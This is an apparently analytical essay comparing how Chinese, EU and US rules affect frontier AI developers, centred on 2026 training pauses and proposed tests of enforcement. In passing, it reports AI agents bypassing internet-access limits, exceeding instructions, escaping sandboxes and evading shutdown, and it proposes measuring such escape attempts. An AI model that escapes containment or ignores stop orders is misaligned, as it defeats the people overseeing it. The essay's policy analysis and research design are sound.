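In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic made four decisions that slowed their own work. Several concerned reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The table's sources are OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* for the August decisions, and Press Trust of India and Reuters reports for the September ones.

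| Decision | Reason given | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | To overhaul research and training systems after the Hugging Face attack | State attorneys general had written to it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment after its models had breached three organisations | Public alarm; no state subpoena to Anthropic is known |
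| OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around limits on its internet access | California was investigating, and OpenAI had disclosed activity on US government websites |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given | The same investigations, and the risk of selling customers an agent that exceeds its instructions |

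In each case, the reported reason was the company's own judgement about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic do not cite a legal duty in any of these accounts. They may still have had other motives, since a company has good reason to present an unavoidable step as a responsible choice.

SB 53's fine is a poor explanation for why a developer would stop training. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in enough within minutes to pay the maximum fine for one violation, so a developer that cared only about that fine would have kept training.

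Commercial interest is a more likely explanation for the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them. Customers would hesitate to give an agent access to their systems if it might ignore instructions, and investors would want to know how often that happens. Delay also helps competitors, but a company might accept that more easily if its main rival was slowing down too, which may be why two such pauses came within weeks of each other.

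The changes differed in size. OpenAI's August pause was short, and the company still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra went further, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a product it could have sold. Of the four changes, this one looks most like what supporters of strict regulation hope a licensing authority would achieve, though as far as the public record shows, no American authority had tested the model and refused permission.

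### What federal officials wanted

The White House accord cannot have caused these decisions, because companies signed it on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made all four. OpenAI had also let outside investigators in before it signed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is worded as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". It could matter later if customers or courts treat its promises as a normal standard of care, but for 2026 it is mainly evidence that the president wanted voluntary controls and opposed slowing development.

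The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry suggests the opposite. The commission enforces federal consumer protection law, and a senior official told Reuters on 30 September that it was examining the dangers that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories might pose to consumers. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, calls this the first official American enforcement action on rogue agents. Alabama's subpoena became public five weeks before the inquiry did, though the inquiry may have started first. An industry-wide inquiry puts some pressure on every company to prepare answers, even if the commission never brings a case.

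The federal government has also tried to see models before release. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April that it could find thousands of software flaws, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of an order requiring models to be "proven safe" before release. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before launch. Companies value good relations with the government, so a request for access may be hard to refuse. But the centre has no formal power to stop a launch, and there is no public case of its findings delaying one.

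The federal government acted more forcefully on foreign access. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 only days earlier. The directive is the most likely reason for the model's suspension, because a company that can't check every user's citizenship can comply only by closing the service to everyone. If so, officials took a leading model off the market within days, using a formal order rather than informal pressure, without any law on frontier AI. They wanted more caution about who could use the model, but made no known demand that Anthropic build or test it differently. China's draft export controls raise the same question about purpose.

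The federal government has used its purchasing power to demand less caution from an AI developer. Early in 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic kept its restrictions and sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. A Chinese company that received the same demand as "administrative guidance" would have had little basis for a lawsuit.

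American officials wanted different things from AI companies. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission pressed for more care, the president resisted a slowdown, and the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on use. A company has more room to follow its own judgement when officials disagree than when they all want the same thing.

American officials, like Chinese ones, can influence a developer without a frontier statute, so comparing Chinese discretion only with America's written duties leaves out much of the American side. The pauses also show that companies can change course sharply because of an accident. Tencent, too, had just seen a season of alarming incidents when it weakened its Hy4 model's cyber functions in November. Analysts who credit Chinese officials with that change need evidence that the incidents alone would not have produced it.

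### Whether liability lay behind the pauses

Defenders of binding law can reply that the companies had legal reasons to pause even if they didn't mention them, and the timing gives this some support. MLex (2026) reports that the states had demanded, apparently in their letter of early August, that OpenAI halt the tests behind the hacking until it could run them safely. About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The European Commission's enforcement powers had also taken effect on 2 August. A second serious attack after those warnings would have been much harder to defend in court than the first.

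Disclosure duties could have had a similar effect, because a company that expects to describe an incident to the AI Office will want to say what it has done to prevent another. SB 53's publication duty may also contribute, because prosecutors can read the safety promises a company publishes.

Anthropic somewhat weakens this argument because it paused similar work in August without any known demand from the states, which suggests that the incidents alone were enough to make a developer pause. But Anthropic had the same duties in Europe, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's lawyers may have seen the same legal risk without receiving a letter.

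Liability can also make companies less open. OpenAI gave the attorney general its count of more than 80 losses of control, and that number is now part of the case against the company. Another developer's lawyers might advise it to look less hard for such events or define them more narrowly. A clear duty to report near misses, with some protection for companies that report promptly, would weaken that incentive.

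The lawsuit could provide better evidence about the pauses than any public statement has. If OpenAI has to hand over its internal discussions from early August, they may show whether its managers were weighing the states' demands and possible damages or mainly trying to regain control of their systems.

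## Comparing the three jurisdictions and designing a decisive test

Court records may eventually show why OpenAI paused its training. Evidence from China is much more limited, and comparisons between the two countries can easily mix different risks. For example, China's strict control of political answers is not evidence of whether California's small fines make models safer.

A fairer comparison gives each instrument a separate row for each kind of risk. Each row records the instrument's legal force, the observed change, and how well the evidence connects the two. In the table below, causal evidence is strong if people involved describe the instrument as the cause and no other explanation fits well. It is moderate if the change closely matches what this instrument in particular requires, and weak if incidents, customers or another law would explain the change equally well.

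| Instrument | Risk | Legal force | Observed change | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Political content | High | Companies retrain chatbots, sometimes over several rounds, until officials accept them | Strong: lawyers who handled filings described it |
| Interim Measures | Catastrophic risk | High for the duty to file, but no known test covers this risk | None known | None, and officials keep their questions secret |
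| The Framework | Loss of control | Low | Some developers published accounts of agents misbehaving in training | Weak: they had commercial reasons to study the problem |
| China's draft export controls | Cyberattack | None until adopted, apart from the duty to register exports | Recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive abilities | Weak: alarming incidents had just occurred |
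| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Catastrophic risk | High | OpenAI and Anthropic told officials about incidents and handed over documents | Moderate for the information, none yet for safer models |
| Code of Practice | Harmful manipulation | Low on its own | OpenAI put this risk back into a published framework | Moderate: OpenAI had dropped it, and SB 53 does not cover it |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | High | Large developers publish safety frameworks | Weak: the major developers already did |

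The Interim Measures have the same legal rank in both of their table rows. Rank therefore can't explain why companies retrain models over politics but, as far as outsiders know, not over pathogens. The Code of Practice is voluntary, yet it seems to have changed a company's written policy, probably because a binding act backs it.

An entry such as "none known" needs a note on how thoroughly the researcher searched. Prabhakar and colleagues record which sources they searched, what evidence was missing and the date they stopped. The same notes would make the table less misleading about China, where a researcher without access to filings could write "none known" regardless of what officials were doing.

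### Why three jurisdictions cannot support a correlation

Ranking China, the EU and the United States by legal force, and again by how much developers changed their practices, would give only weak evidence that one predicts the other. Three items have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six, and would either match or be exact opposites one time in three.

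Adding another explanation makes this worse, because a linear model with two explanatory factors will normally fit any three points exactly. Someone who combined legal force with, say, developers' computing power could therefore account for all three jurisdictions without learning whether either factor matters.

The seven rows aren't independent, so treating them as seven cases doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI appears in several of them, and the summer's incidents may have influenced developers everywhere.

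Adding more countries to the comparison would help a little. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and relies partly on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Japan's 2025 statute lets the government request information and publicise noncompliance, but sets no fines for companies. Comparing the two could help separate the effect of a law's rank from the effect of its penalties. Prabhakar and colleagues include both countries among their eight jurisdictions, but they chose the eight for their differences and warn that the sample is not representative. A larger sample would also need enough frontier developers in each country to compare their behaviour.

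### What else differs between China and the West

The most obvious difference is computing power. ChinaTalk reported in October 2026 that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At least three American models have used more than five times as much. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce its own in large numbers.

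A developer with a weaker model may have fewer dangerous abilities to test for, so weak regulation is only one possible reason for it to run fewer tests than OpenAI. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies now discuss, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But Huawei sells AI chips, so he has an interest in faster AI development. Chinese developers and outside testers have also reported forged instructions and sandbox escapes, which suggest that the best Chinese models already pose some of these risks.

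One remedy is to compare models of similar ability, regardless of release date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. With the current gap, a Chinese model from December 2026 should be compared with an American model from May or June. But at that time the attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened and the EU couldn't yet enforce its duties. Matching models by ability therefore means comparing companies that faced different laws and had seen different accidents.

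Because Chinese developers learn from American models, American decisions can also delay Chinese models. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might therefore contribute to a late Chinese launch in 2027, even if Chinese officials did nothing.

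Open weights also complicate the comparison. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces the Chinese preference for them to the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when many laboratories first built on Meta's open models. The practice therefore predates the Framework, and it has won Chinese companies users around the world. A developer that publishes weights has to deal with a dangerous ability before release, whereas Anthropic could limit who used Mythos and monitor their use. A Chinese developer that removes an ability may be no more cautious, and under no more official pressure, than an American one that keeps it behind an access control.

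What a company would have done without the state is also harder to determine in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* argues that private companies drive development, while local governments compete with public money to attract them. A developer may therefore have several reasons to please officials, and a researcher would struggle to separate them. Companies also influence the rules. The Framework's second version acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei, so if either follows the text, TC260 may have written down what the company already did. OpenAI's influence on SB 53 creates a similar problem in California.

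Disclosure varies even among models that have been tested. In July 2025 the Chinese industry ministry's research institute published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, leaving two in other categories. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute has found high risks but has anonymised most of the results it reports. Outsiders therefore can't track a named model between rounds to see whether its developer fixed anything. The institute presumably can, and it could publish the changes without naming the companies.

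### What each claim predicts

If Chinese guidance has strong practical force, we would expect developers to begin testing for weapons, hacking and loss-of-control risks soon after officials raise them, without waiting for a binding standard. We would also expect officials to occasionally hold back a launch over such a risk. We would expect Western statutes to mostly produce documents, with few changes to models or testing.

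If Chinese enforcement is mainly content control, developers would respond quickly to new political demands. On catastrophic risk, they would respond to accidents, customers and foreign law until Chinese officials introduced a test that a model could fail. Officials would return filings and require retraining because of what a chatbot says about the party, but never because it could help someone build something dangerous.

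If either claim is true, companies will retrain chatbots to satisfy the CAC on politics, so further examples of political censorship can't show which is right. A low number of Chinese fines can't show this either, because officials who can delay a product seldom need to fine anyone, whichever risk they care about.

A third view is that a rule's effect depends on whether the authority has the capacity and will to enforce it. This view differs from the others in predicting that the same text will have more effect after an authority hires evaluators or gains political support. In the EU, a researcher could check whether developers respond differently if the AI Office gets the 38 extra posts it wants.

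### Six feasible tests

The results in the table would count against one claim or the other, but none would be conclusive alone because each test has a likely way of failing.

| Test | Counts against strong guidance | Counts against content control |
|---|---|---|
| The same developer before and after the EU's enforcement powers began | A Chinese developer starts testing for loss of control only when the AI Office asks about it | Its records show that it started earlier, after Chinese officials raised the subject |
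| Chinese agent developers before and after a mandatory standard | Their agents change only once the standard is about to bind them | Their agents change after the voluntary guidance of May 2026 |
| One model's versions in several markets | The Chinese version is stricter only on politics | The Chinese version is also stricter on weapons and hacking |
| Responses to comparable incidents | Chinese officials leave the response to the company | Chinese officials make the company pause or retrain |
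| Interviews with filing lawyers and safety staff | Nobody recalls an official question about catastrophic risk | People at several companies recall one that changed a model |
| Records of refused or delayed filings | Content explains every long wait | A dangerous ability explains at least some of them |

#### The same developer before and after the EU's powers

This test needs dated versions of a developer's safety policies, records of when it began each kind of safety test, and its answers to the AI Office. These could be compared for July 2025 (before the duties applied), July 2026 (before the Commission could enforce them) and July 2027. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe would be a good subject, and a similar developer that doesn't sell there could serve as a control. If both add the same safety tests at the same time, European law is probably not the reason. If American companies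 add safety tests that no earlier policy or state law explains, that would count against the idea that Western statutes have little practical force.

The most likely problem is that the attack on Hugging Face came just before the powers began, giving companies a separate reason to improve security. Manipulation tests are a better measure because the attack gave companies no new reason to run them. The developer's answers are also confidential, so a researcher may have to wait for the Commission to publish a summary.

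#### Agent developers before and after a mandatory standard

China's planned standard on agent safety offers a chance to compare guidance with binding law on the same subject. The CAC and two other bodies issued their joint policy on agents on 8 May 2026. Developers' behaviour between that date and the first public draft of the standard would show what guidance can do alone, because once the draft is out, companies may be anticipating the binding rule.

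Open weights make this test easier. Researchers can still download old versions of many Chinese models, put them in identical sandboxes and measure how often each tries to escape or ignores an order to stop. They can do this without the developers' cooperation, and can measure the "before" period years later. But downloaded weights lack the filters and permissions of the finished product, so researchers would also need to record the commercial agents' behaviour at the time.

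Other events could produce the same improvement. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that in the last two weeks of April a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw, an agent system then popular in China. Official bodies had already issued warnings about it. Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company that gives its staff modified versions of OpenClaw, built six layers of defence. A company that tightened its agents' permissions in May may therefore have done so because it was worried about hackers. Attempts to evade shutdown are a better measure, since fixing ordinary security flaws would not necessarily reduce them.

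American chip policy could also distort the result. On 16 November the US Commerce Department set out a rule restricting Chinese developers' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Hindustan Times' *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access and smuggling had together roughly doubled the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. If Chinese launches slow in 2027, a chip shortage may explain it better than a safety standard would.

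#### One model in several markets

A researcher could put the same questions about politics and dangerous subjects such as hacking to a model's Chinese service, its foreign service and its downloadable weights. Professional translators should check that the questions mean the same in each language. Suppose the Chinese service refuses 95% of political questions and 80% of hacking questions, while the foreign one refuses 45% and 78%. The gap would be 50 percentage points for politics but only two for hacking, which would suggest that whatever makes the company stricter in China concerns politics.

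If the Chinese and foreign versions refuse hacking requests equally, Chinese officials could still be the reason, because a company may find it cheaper to make one model refuse such requests everywhere. The release notes might help if they show that the refusals appeared in China first and spread abroad later. A foreign version that was stricter on hacking would be more surprising and would suggest that foreign customers or laws had more influence.

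#### Comparable incidents

The attack on Hugging Face has no publicly known Chinese equivalent, and comparing it with a Chinese company's laboratory test would make Chinese officials look passive simply because the test was less serious. Less serious cases are easier to match. In a British test, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around its sandbox, according to The Standard. A researcher could look for an American model with a similar ability to hack that also got around its sandbox in an outside test and hurt nobody. For each case, the researcher would record what the developer changed in the next 90 days, whether it delayed a release, and which officials had contacted it.

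Choosing incidents that outside testers discovered reduces the disclosure problem, because a British institute or an American start-up does not need a Chinese company's permission to publish. But contact between Moonshot and the CAC could still stay private, and it may be years before there are enough matching cases.

#### Interviews

A new study could build on Bit Wise's interviews by asking 20 lawyers from different provinces about each lawyer's ten most recent large-model filings. Interviewers would do better to start with an open question, such as what officials last asked a company to change, and mention weapons or loss of control only afterwards. Safety staff at the developers behind those filings could then confirm or correct the lawyers' accounts.

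If none of those 200 filings had involved a request about catastrophic risk, the researcher could put a rough upper limit on how common such requests are. At a true rate of 1.5%, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A rate above 1.5% would therefore be unlikely, if the filings were typical and the lawyers remembered them well and spoke freely. The threat could still be effective at a lower rate, because in the earlier cost example a small chance of delay cost as much as the expected EU fine. The interviewers should also ask managers how likely they think such a delay is.

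The main danger is that the people who know most will refuse to talk. A lawyer who describes an official's private instruction could lose clients or get into trouble with the authorities. Those who do talk may repeat a story that has circulated in the profession, so three accounts of a delayed launch could all be about one company.

#### Refused and delayed filings

The most direct evidence would be a list of filings with the submission date, the acceptance date, and the official reason for each round of retraining. It should include the companies that gave up. A researcher could then check whether more capable models took longer to be accepted, after allowing for the number of political answers officials had rejected. If acceptance times for capable models grew after officials began to warn about loss of control, that would weaken the content-control claim.

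The CAC has this information but publishes only the acceptances. Company accounts might include a little of it. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, and it might mention a long delay to a major product if the delay mattered enough to investors. The export registrations that the commerce ministry has collected since October are another possible source. ChinaTalk thinks officials want the registrations to help them decide which technologies to license, but the officials have not promised to publish them.

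Planned Chinese legislation may make testing easier. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report of the Chinese planning agency's briefing on 3 November, says officials intend to assess regularly how the new rules work in practice, and plan transition periods and regulatory trials in individual industries. If some industries come under the rules before others, researchers could compare them over the same months, so chips and foreign incidents would distort the comparison less. It would still matter whether officials published their assessments.

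### What a delayed launch, or none, would show

The value of a single delay depends on how often delays would happen if each claim were true. Suppose that, if Chinese enforcement reaches catastrophic risk, there is a 0.30 probability of at least one launch delay over such a risk in a year. If enforcement does not reach it, the probability is 0.05, because officials might still react to one unusual case. These numbers are invented. A person who begins with even odds and then sees a delay should update to:

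(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 86%

If everyone would hear of any delay and none occurs, the probability that enforcement reaches catastrophic risk falls to:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

Even with full publicity, a year without a delay is weaker evidence than a delay would be, because no delay was the more likely outcome under both claims.

Now suppose that only one delay in five becomes public. The probability of hearing about one is then 0.06 if enforcement reaches catastrophic risk and 0.01 if it does not. After a year of silence, the probability becomes:

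(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

This is close to the person's initial estimate. The difference grows over time. If every delay became public, five independent years without a reported delay would lower the probability to about 18%. If only one delay in five became public, the same record would lower it to only about 44%.

China probably resembles the secretive version of the example, since incident reports, rejected filings and informal requests there usually stay private. In the United States, OpenAI announced its August pause itself. Comparing the two countries by public cases would therefore be misleading. If China had five delays, one of them public, and the United States had two, both public, American developers would look twice as cautious as Chinese ones.

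A confirmed delay would still raise the probability to 86% despite secrecy, because secrecy reduces 0.30 and 0.05 by the same proportion. But if there were also a 2% chance each year that journalists wrongly attributed a delay to catastrophic risk, a report of one would raise the probability to only about 73%. A developer's own dated statement, or two sources who could not have heard the story from each other, would make such an error less likely.

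Silence is also hard to interpret when enforcement works well. Companies that expect officials to object to a dangerous ability may remove it before they apply, which leaves officials no reason to delay. Suppose this lowers the yearly probability of a delay under real enforcement from 0.30 to 0.10. A year without a delay would then leave the probability that enforcement is real at about 49%, even if every delay were made public. A researcher would have to look for changes made during development, so safety staff would be as useful to interview as lawyers.

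Interviews could make the absence of reported delays more informative if they uncovered delays that companies had kept private. If they raised the share of delays that outsiders learn about from one in five to four in five, a year without a reported case would lower a 50% probability to about 44% instead of 49%. Researchers should write down their own estimates in place of 0.30 and 0.05 before they start, because they could easily decide afterwards that a delay had been likely all along.
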